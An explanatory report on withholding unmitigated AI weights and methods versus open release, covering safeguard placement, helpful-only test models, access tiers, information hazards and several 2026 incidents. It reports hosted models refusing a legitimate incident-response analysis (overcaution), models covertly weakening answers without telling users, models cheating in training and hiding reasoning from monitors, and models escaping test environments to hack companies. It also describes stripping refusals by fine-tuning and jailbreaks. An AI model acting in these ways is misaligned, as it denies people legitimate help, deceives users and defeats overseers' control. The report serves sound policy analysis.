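# Why Unmitigated AI Model Weights and Some Methods Are Withheld from the Public, and What Vetted Parties Are Shown Instead

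## What an unmitigated model is and what its release gives away

Companies that develop advanced AI models decide how much of each one to release to the public. Some publish the whole trained model for anyone to download, while others keep it on their own servers and let people use it through an app or a paid connection. Companies typically keep private any version of a model that has no safety measures and answers whatever it is asked, and some also withhold technical methods that they think could do harm if misused. They sometimes show this material, under conditions, to selected outsiders such as government testers or security researchers.

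People disagree about whether companies should withhold unmitigated model weights and some methods, and much of the disagreement is about facts. They dispute whether safety measures survive once a model is public, what harm public models have done so far, and whether a method stays secret when its discoverer keeps quiet about it. They also dispute whether disclosure to vetted parties (people or organisations whose identity, purpose and security someone has checked) can serve the same purposes as disclosure to everyone. The answers depend on what a model consists of and which parts of it contain the safety measures.

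### How developers build a model, and where safety measures enter

A model of this kind is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and after billions or trillions of examples they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

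The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images or other data. They then pretrain the model on that data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones (reinforcement learning). They then combine the model with other software to make a usable product, and deploy it. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

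A safety intervention, or mitigation, is any step meant to reduce harmful use, and developers can add one at several of these stages. The earliest option is to remove dangerous material from the data before the model learns from it. This is attractive because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and it is hard to remove later. But filtering is difficult to do well. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe one filter that used less than 1% of the training run's computing power but threw out many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. They also doubt that filtering can separate knowledge useful for attack from knowledge useful for defence in a field like hacking, where the two overlap heavily.

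Safeguards are also trained into the weights themselves. In post-training, developers reward the model for refusing harmful requests, and the tendency to refuse is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned.

The last place is the software around the model. A developer who hosts a model can run one separate program to read each request and another to read each reply. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement for two versions of one model, gives an example. When someone using Fable 5 asks about certain high-risk topics, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic tuned this safeguard cautiously, so it sometimes catches harmless requests. On average, it triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A host can also check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts.

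The weights include none of this outer layer. A filter works on a hosted model because every request has to pass through the host's servers. Someone who downloads the weights chooses the software that runs them, and can leave the filter out. Casper and colleagues think it is worth publishing a filter alongside the weights, but they call such tools trivial for the holder to disable. Labels that mark text or images as AI-made have the same weakness when the host's software adds them. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer restrict who gets access, monitor what users do or roll the model back.

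Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an account of the company's tests before release, reports that the two models share "identical model weights". Fable is open to the general public and Mythos only to vetted users. They differ in the safeguards that block dual-use work, meaning work with both legitimate and harmful applications, in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A thief who copied Fable's weights would therefore have Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, with access to Mythos by application, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

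### Base, mitigated, unmitigated and helpful-only models

A base model is the direct output of pretraining. A mitigated model, the kind the public normally uses, has gone through safety interventions, usually refusal training plus filters. An unmitigated or pre-mitigation model has had no such interventions. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) also require that an unmitigated model refuse no requests and be about as capable as the mitigated version, or more so, on uncontroversial subjects. A helpful-only model is one that a developer has trained to comply with every request, often so that testers can measure its abilities without interference from refusals.

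A base model, which has not yet been taught to refuse, usually makes a poor unmitigated model. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, so a test on the base model would tend to understate what the finished product can do. A tester would rather have the finished model without its refusals, but that version may never have existed. Developers often post-train for several goals at once, including refusal, so no saved copy has the full abilities without the refusals. Bowen and colleagues conclude that in such cases the developer has to build a helpful-only model specially for testing.

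If the developer also filtered the training data, there is no true "before" version to recover, because no copy of the model ever had the missing knowledge. A helpful-only model made from it would comply with requests but lack that knowledge. Bowen and colleagues define unmitigated models by refusal, so their definition would still include this one.

To check how good a stand-in a helpful-only model is, Bowen and colleagues retrained five models from Meta's openly available Llama 3 family to be helpful-only. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 got 64% of a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions right both before and after retraining, while its refusal rate on dangerous open-ended requests fell from 46% to 8%. The 8-billion-weight version went from 54% to 52% on the questions, and its refusal rate fell from 80% to 8%. The retraining therefore greatly reduced refusals but had little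 effect on the models' chemistry knowledge, at least by the multiple-choice measure. The accuracy of their open-ended answers showed no clear trend, and Bowen and colleagues put less trust in that measure. They also concede that a helpful-only model built purely for testing is one more dangerous object that a company has to keep secure.

Companies' labels do not always show how much mitigation a model still has. Anthropic used to test "low-refusal" versions without specifying how rarely they refused, and Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta had tested "without guardrails" still refused requests. In this report's terms, Mythos 5.1 is a mitigated model with some of its outer filters removed, although Anthropic's more recent *System Card* describes it at one point as having no safeguards. It still refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and Anthropic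 keeps a separate helpful-only version for some tests.

### The ladder of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of model openness, though people often speak only of "open" and "closed" models. The table below follows those levels and adds a last column showing what the developer keeps.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | What the developer still controls |
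|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Everything |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website | Filters, accounts, monitoring, withdrawal |
| Hosted model via an API (a connection for other software) | Send requests from their own programs | The same |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train a customised version on the host's system | The same, plus checks on the training examples |
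| Downloadable weights | Run, alter and copy the model on their own machines | Licence terms |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study how the developer made the model | Licence terms |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | Nothing |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code.

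The largest step in access is from hosted fine-tuning to downloadable weights. Hosted fine-tuning is already risky, because researchers have repeatedly got harmful training examples past the screening that hosts usually do. But a host that finds a problem can shut down the service. OpenAI went back to the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that its April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but could not take back the copies. Developers can release a closed model's weights later but can't undo the release, which is much of the appeal of staged release, where they decide at each step whether to widen access further.

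People who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, needed at least eight high-end Nvidia chips even at reduced numerical precision, or some $200,000 of hardware before the cost of servers. Tse and colleagues infer that the misuse risk from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That seems right but incomplete. The barrier is lower than the purchase price suggests because people can rent the chips, and developers can train small models to imitate large ones, a technique called distillation. Some of the small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer.

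*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for testers. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune. A developer can offer some of these deeper tools through a controlled connection without handing over the weights. The level of access is separate from which version of the model the tester gets. Black-box access to a helpful-only model can reveal more about danger than deeper access to a mitigated one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU's code of practice includes the version with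 the fewest mitigations in adequate access for outside evaluators.

### Weights, data, methods and test results

Charnock and colleagues separate access to a model from information about it, and a developer can give out either without the other. Someone who receives the weights can use the model without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it, or understanding how the developer produced it. Training data lets others check what the model learned from, but anyone who wants to build a comparable model from it still has to pay for the training.

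An algorithmic method is a technique or piece of design knowledge, as distinct from the weights or data it produces. It is harder to contain than either because it fits in a few pages or one person's memory, and someone who learns it can apply it to models the original developer never worked on. Summaries of test results are mostly harmless to share and valuable to the public, who otherwise have only the company's word. But a full account of which safeguards failed, and how, would help an attacker as much as an auditor. Restricted disclosure, which gives selected parties information, data or model access under conditions, is meant to preserve the benefits of sharing while avoiding the harm.

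These categories overlap. Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so a company that never publishes its weights still gives away some of the model's capability each time the model answers a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by leading models.

### Dangerous or safe, willing or unwilling

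Bowen and colleagues argue that a developer needs test results from both the unmitigated and the mitigated model. Tests on the unmitigated model estimate the harm someone could do if every safeguard failed, while tests on the mitigated model estimate the harm someone could do through the product as sold. Both estimates are lower bounds, because an attacker may find a trick that the testers missed. Together they give four cases.

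| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to host and to release as open weights | May be safe to deploy; needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe to host with restrictions; keep the weights secure and offer no white-box access | Not fit for any deployment until the safeguards improve |

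The safety of a hosted service depends on both the model's capabilities and how well it refuses harmful requests, while the safety of open weights depends only on capabilities. Bowen and colleagues call open-weight release of a model with dangerous capabilities clearly unsafe however well it refuses, on the premise that people who hold the weights can undo the refusals. How far that premise holds is a separate question. If it holds, a developer who wants to publish weights can argue only that the model is unable to do serious harm, while a host can also argue that its safeguards work. Some developers now test whether their model is unable to do serious harm by worst-case fine-tuning, in which they train it further to estimate the most harm an attacker could get from the weights.

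Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four models that have since been replaced by newer ones, so the results illustrate the scheme but are not a guide to current products. They had no access to the unmitigated versions, so they tested the ordinary models with about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry relevant to weapons. The questions were bland enough that the models almost never refused to answer, and the researchers treated each score as a lower bound on what the model knew. To measure willingness to answer, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that an automated filter classed as unsafe, and used another automated grader to judge whether the models complied.

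| Model | Accuracy on the questions | Compliance with dangerous requests | Verdict if 60% accuracy is too high | Verdict if up to 80% is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% | No deployment without stronger safeguards | Deployable, but refusals need work before the next model |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 10–15% | Hosted only, with the weights kept secure | Deployable, perhaps even as open weights |
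| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | 10–15% | Perhaps safe even as open weights | Unchanged |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | 10–15% | Perhaps safe even as open weights | Unchanged |

At the 60% threshold, GPT-4o and o1 have similar capability but get different verdicts because GPT-4o complies far more often. A company that tested only capability would have missed this difference. Raising the threshold to 80% changes both verdicts, even though the models are the same. GPT-4o goes from unfit for any deployment to deployable. Bowen and colleagues say only that o1 might be suitable for deployment, but their scheme puts it among the models that are probably safe to release as open weights.

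The sorting of these models is more sensitive to the accuracy cut-off than to the compliance cut-off. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary from FAR.AI, the research organisation where Bowen and colleagues work, sets the compliance cut-off at 20%, but any figure between 15% and 50% would have sorted the models the same way. That is somewhat reassuring because the sample was small, with 10–15% of 39 requests amounting to only four to six answers. Lowering the accuracy cut-off to 50% would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the dangerous group, and lowering it to 40% would add Gemini. FAR.AI calls both cut-offs arbitrary, chosen to show how the scheme works. A real accuracy cut-off would need evidence of what a person could do with a model that scores 60% but not with one that scores 50%, and multiple-choice questions cannot provide it.

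Developers now tend to base release decisions on what a model would let someone do. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare expertise needed to make a new one. That puts the model in the bottom row of the scheme, where good safeguards can justify offering a hosted service but not publishing the weights.

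The scheme of Bowen and colleagues does not account for what is already in circulation. If a model's dangerous knowledge is equally available from a search engine or last year's open weights, publishing another copy may add little risk. The risk a release adds beyond existing models and tools is usually called marginal risk, and someone who judges releases by it could accept a model that the four-way scheme would rule out. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that each release also moves the baseline for the next one, so a series of small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large one.

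## The case for withholding

The main argument for keeping dangerous weights private is that nobody can undo their release. Developers make mistakes about what their models can do and who will misuse them, and a company that has published the weights cannot withdraw them when it discovers such a mistake.

A model's host can monitor use, close accounts, limit how many requests each customer sends, update safeguards and shut the model down. None of this works on a downloaded copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), an assessment by the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" when the model has dangerous abilities.

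Some partial remedies remain after a model's weights are released. Websites that distribute the model can take it down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) suggests that this deters many casual misusers. It doesn't stop a determined person from finding a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone switch to it.

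An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose criminals use a new model for 50 attacks a day, and the developer finds out after two weeks, when there have been 700 attacks. If the developer hosts the model, it closes the accounts and fixes the safeguard, and the attacks stop. If the criminals have downloaded the weights, they can carry on. Even if takedowns and warnings to likely victims cut the rate to 20 a day, there will be another 7,020 attacks over the remaining 351 days of the year, for a total of 7,720, about eleven times as many as with the hosted model. The example overstates the benefit of hosting by assuming that the criminals have no other model to move to. It also understates the harm from open release, because a developer that can't see how people use its model may take much longer than two weeks to notice the attacks.

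### Judging weights by the worst version

A developer who publishes weights also makes possible every model that someone could build from them. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four groups: ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers with one powerful machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors whose expertise and computing power match the developer's. Only the last two groups can make the difficult changes, but one team has to make them only once. If it removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result, ordinary users can download and run a model they could not have made themselves.

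This undermines the usual safety test. Toh and Jain point out that a developer tests one particular model before release, and the results are weak evidence about the altered versions that follow. Nobody is required to test those versions before using them.

Tse and colleagues therefore judge a hosted model by what it can do as the company runs it, with safeguards in place, but judge open weights by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model becomes unacceptably dangerous when it scores 70 on some test. A hosted model that scores 60 is below that threshold. If a strong team could add 15 points through further training, the same model would be above the threshold as open weights, and the developer could publish the weights only of models that score below 55. Open weights also reach a greater variety of people and settings,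 which is another reason for caution.

Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own leading models, helped write this argument. It does not share the obvious interest that companies selling only hosted access have in a stricter standard for open weights.

Tse and colleagues don't specify how much lower the threshold should be, leaving that to an overall judgement that includes how well society could withstand the harm. They accept that open models can improve society's defences, and that volunteers who find and fix problems might justify raising the threshold over time. A host that offers fine-tuning should also account for altered versions, since its screening can fail.

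### Buying time for defenders

Withholding can be useful even if it only delays the spread of an ability. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI wrote that AI with advanced hacking skills will almost certainly become available worldwide. The company aims to use a temporary lead to build lasting defences before attackers catch up.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, give a similar reason for Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. By September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, also had strong abilities of this kind, so the defenders' head start had lasted about five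 months.

That fits what AISI had measured on earlier models. It gave GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each. The model did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

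Withholding becomes less valuable as the gap shrinks, because defenders have less time to use what they learn. How much they can fix in four to seven months probably matters more than the length of the delay.

### Dangerous knowledge

The case for withholding extends to knowledge as well as weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea whose details a suitably prepared person may be able to work out. Sometimes a demonstration is enough, as when the first atomic bomb showed every other government that such a bomb was possible. Even repeating public facts can be hazardous if it draws attention to the most effective ways to do harm.

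By this reasoning, a method can be more dangerous to publish than a single model. A published model has limited capabilities and newer models overtake it, but a method can also improve future models. Suppose a new technique cuts the cost of training a dangerous model from $200 million to $20 million (both figures are invented). Publishing one model trained this way gives attackers that model, while publishing the technique lets any group with $20 million train its own, and train a better one the next year. A company can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data before publishing the weights, but it has no equivalent precaution for a technique meant to make models more capable.

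Weights are ready to use, but a method needs people with the skill and money to apply it. The argument for withholding a method is therefore strongest when the method is cheap to apply, or when rival companies and governments have everything they need except the idea.

Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harm. Clumsy attempts at suppression can also backfire, since an adversary can learn from them which ideas are valuable. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests, which is a fair worry about AI companies that profit from keeping their methods secret.

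### One willing publisher is enough

If several people make the same discovery and one of them publishes it, the others' silence achieves little. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when each person can publish without the others' agreement, too much gets published, even when everyone means well.

In the model, each of *N* people estimates the value to society of publishing, with some independent random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is negative, each person has some probability *p* of wrongly estimating that it is positive, and the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, *p* is about 16%, and the chance of publication rises to about 50%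 with four people and 82% with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because publication depends only on the most optimistic estimate.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether this was a mistake.

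The proposed remedy is for each person to become less willing to act alone, by discussing the decision with the others, deferring to them, or discounting their own optimism. In a version of the model where good and bad ideas are equally common, four people do best if each publishes only when they estimate the idea's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero.

Other implications of the model are less favourable to withholding. If publication would be good for society, having many potential publishers helps, because someone will publish even if the rest are too cautious. A reply titled *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues themselves note the reverse problem, that useful actions are blocked too often when any one person can block them. Their remedy also relies on everyone following it. A company that withholds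 a method on its own bears all the disadvantages of doing so, and may only delay publication until a less cautious rival publishes.

### Who makes the case now

In *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 blog post, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that several companies had released open-weight models with hacking skills only a few months behind the best. He thought the next one, due at the end of the month, was likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name it, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* noted that he linked to GLM-5.3. Brockman said OpenAI had restricted its own models' hacking abilities to trusted defenders earlier in the year, to give them an advantage over attackers. He did not call for a ban on open weights. Most of his post advises organisations on how to protect themselves, and he thinks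 AI may eventually favour defenders.

OpenAI competes with free models, so Brockman's warning needs outside evidence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the threat might be overstated. It cited a joint test by the US and UK governments' AI institutes of Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model. On 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, running any code it chose on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. This is weak evidence against a warning about GLM-5.3, which is considerably better than Kimi K3 at this kind of work. In Z.AI's own tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 54% to Kimi K3's 32%, still well below the best closed models at 77–78%.

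*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a November report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, even as hosted services with the weights withheld. These employees worry less about criminals than about the models themselves, which have become better at cheating in training and at hiding their reasoning from the people who monitor them. Some want to keep future models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

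The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean dozens of employees or thousands. The headline's claim that the models are too powerful to ever release also goes further than some of the sources, who think researchers can solve the problem. Still, the sources have direct knowledge of unreleased models, and their employers lose money by holding a model back.

### Models that stay inside the company

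A withheld model can still do harm, because its developer usually keeps testing and using it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI said its own models had broken out of a test environment and carried out the attack (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). According to Brockman, they combined previously unknown software flaws with login details leaked online. Anthropic's models had also escaped internal tests and hacked companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

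Supporters of withholding can reply that a company that holds the only copies of a model can at least stop using them. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its risk framework. Days later, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had halted some internal activities with a new model. It could not have stopped anyone else from using published weights. But Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their account of open-weight risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. For accidents like the one at Hugging Face, how carefully a company contains its models may matter more than whether it publishes them.

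Theft is a more direct threat to the case for withholding, because a thief gets the weights without the outer safeguards and has no reputation or business to protect. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. But closed models are on average more capable than open ones, which makes them attractive to attackers ranging from amateur hackers to governments. Some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and dishonest employees, while others have made no public promise. Data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Companies could make some improvements quickly, but securing their buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years, and they lack governments' classified intelligence about threats.

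## The case for open release and publication

When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders depend on it to describe the model accurately, keep offering it and set fair rules for its use. Supporters of open release think this gives too much control to a few companies and governments. They also think people can do useful things with a downloaded model that a hosted service doesn't allow.

### Outside checks and research

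Anyone who downloads a model can test the developer's claims, look for flaws and publish the results. Tse and colleagues count this scrutiny among the main benefits of open weights. The host of a closed model can change it at any time, but a downloaded copy stays the same, so another team can repeat a test on it a year later.

Outsiders who find problems in hosted models have fewer options. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers offering any concrete way to report a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. For jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons, both companies make researchers sign agreements not to publish without permission, and then grade the severity of the flaw themselves. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed another developer, SpaceXAI,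 about a jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose looser agreements and an independent body to receive reports, rather than open weights. Closed developers could accept both changes. A host can also usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it.

The argument from research is stronger, because some work can't be done through an ordinary hosted service. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, need access to those calculations. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by a US government agency, cites public comments on what researchers had done with open weights, such as using Mistral 7B, a small French model, to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten.

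Open weights help less with reproducibility. Other scientists can rerun the developer's tests, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the training requires the data and code.

Publishing methods has similar benefits. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, and universities and rival companies built on it. Some researchers, such as Craig Gidney in quantum computing, favour publication even when a method could do harm.

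### Running a model locally

People who run a model on their own machines don't have to send their data to anyone and can work without an internet connection. They can also fine-tune it for languages and specialised jobs that large companies neglect. Safeguards on hosted models can reduce privacy. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it keeps customers' data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and that it has lost goodwill with customers as a result.

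Open models are often cheaper too. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens (short chunks of text) written by its open V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for the same amount from Fable 5. DeepSeek estimated that its model was three to six months behind the best models.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open weights an example of an open model helping defenders after hosted models had refused. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first asked leading hosted models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on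 the company's own servers. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and none of the attacker's data left the company. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) later identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes both men and notes that Delangue's business depends on open models. In its own, more cautious disclosure, Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers, but adds that the incident is not an argument against safeguards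 on hosted models.

Safeguards seem to have stopped closed models from helping Hugging Face defend itself in an emergency, and an open model, GLM-5.2, did the job. Anthropic could have prevented the refusals by approving Hugging Face in advance for a less restricted model, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its data outside the company. GLM-5.2 was also some months behind the best closed models, so defenders may not need the latest weights to be public.

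### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A month earlier, Anthropic's customers had learned how quickly they could lose access to a hosted model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the events, relying mostly on unnamed sources. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that it had bypassed the model's safeguards and accessed capabilities that threatened national security. At least five other companies called officials.

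On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government then gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That evening the government put both models under export controls, which barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic had cut off all customers by about 10 p.m.

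Anthropic said the supposed jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access. DW reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

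Politicians outside the United States took this as a warning. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said others can unplug infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the cut-off, described it as a step towards making such actions normal. The French developer Mistral was already selling open-weight models that no foreign government could switch off, and The Next Web wrote that the suspension had given customers a practical reason to buy them.

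A downloaded copy of Fable 5 would have kept working after the suspension. But open weights remove only part of the dependence, because users still rely on whoever owns the computers that run them. Nolan cites an estimate that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The suspension also shows the advantage that supporters of withholding care about most, which is that a withheld model can be withdrawn quickly. Fable 5 was unavailable within hours of the order, which would have been valuable if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared.

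It is also unclear how much open weights spread economic power. Tse and colleagues expect them to help new companies compete, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists their effect on market concentration as a key gap in the evidence. Free models help small firms build products, but they could undercut small developers that need to sell access to their own models.

### Commercial motives

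Critics of closed developers suspect them of using safety to justify protecting their business. Fable 5 gave these critics an example even before the suspension. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card revealed that it would deliberately weaken its answers to requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said the restriction avoided speeding up the people most willing to break its terms.

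Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for this kind of research while hindering everyone else. Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible to users, but didn't remove it.

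Companies that release open weights on principle also benefit financially. On the first trading day after the Fable 5 cut-off, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and its shares rose over 30%. Gordon quotes its announcement that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". When it introduced GLM-5.3, Z.AI said the open world needed "an open shield", and reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* notes that Z.AI also admitted it couldn't control what people did with GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

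A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong. Anthropic's restriction would have protected its lead, and might also have slowed less careful developers. Outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone which reason mattered more. They can give more weight to statements that go against a company's interest, such as Z.AI's admission about GLM-5.3.

### Marginal risk and how it accumulates

Most supporters of openness accept that some people will misuse open models, but they argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what already exists. In their view, blocking a model that adds little risk sacrifices its benefits and prevents little harm. On one test of biological knowledge, for example, OpenAI found that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b did about as well as other leading open models, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for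 Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Closed developers also use this argument when it helps their case. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that other public models could find the same software flaws.

Comparing capabilities alone can understate the risk of an open release. If the only other models with some dangerous ability are hosted ones with good safeguards, an open release can add a lot of risk even if it scores no higher than they do on any test.

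Small increases in risk can accumulate quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each new open model raises the yearly chance of some disaster by 5% over its previous level, and every developer considers 5% acceptable. After ten releases the chance would be 63% higher than at the start, and after twenty it would be more than two and a half times as high. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says developers or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. In this example, a limit of 25% above the original level would allow four releases and block the fifth.

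This is a good answer to anyone who judges each release only against the last one. It is less helpful to a single developer, who can't stop others from publishing similar models. NTIA likewise notes that if other countries don't restrict open weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. A limit on total risk therefore works only if it binds most of the developers who could exceed it.

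### Greenblatt's argument

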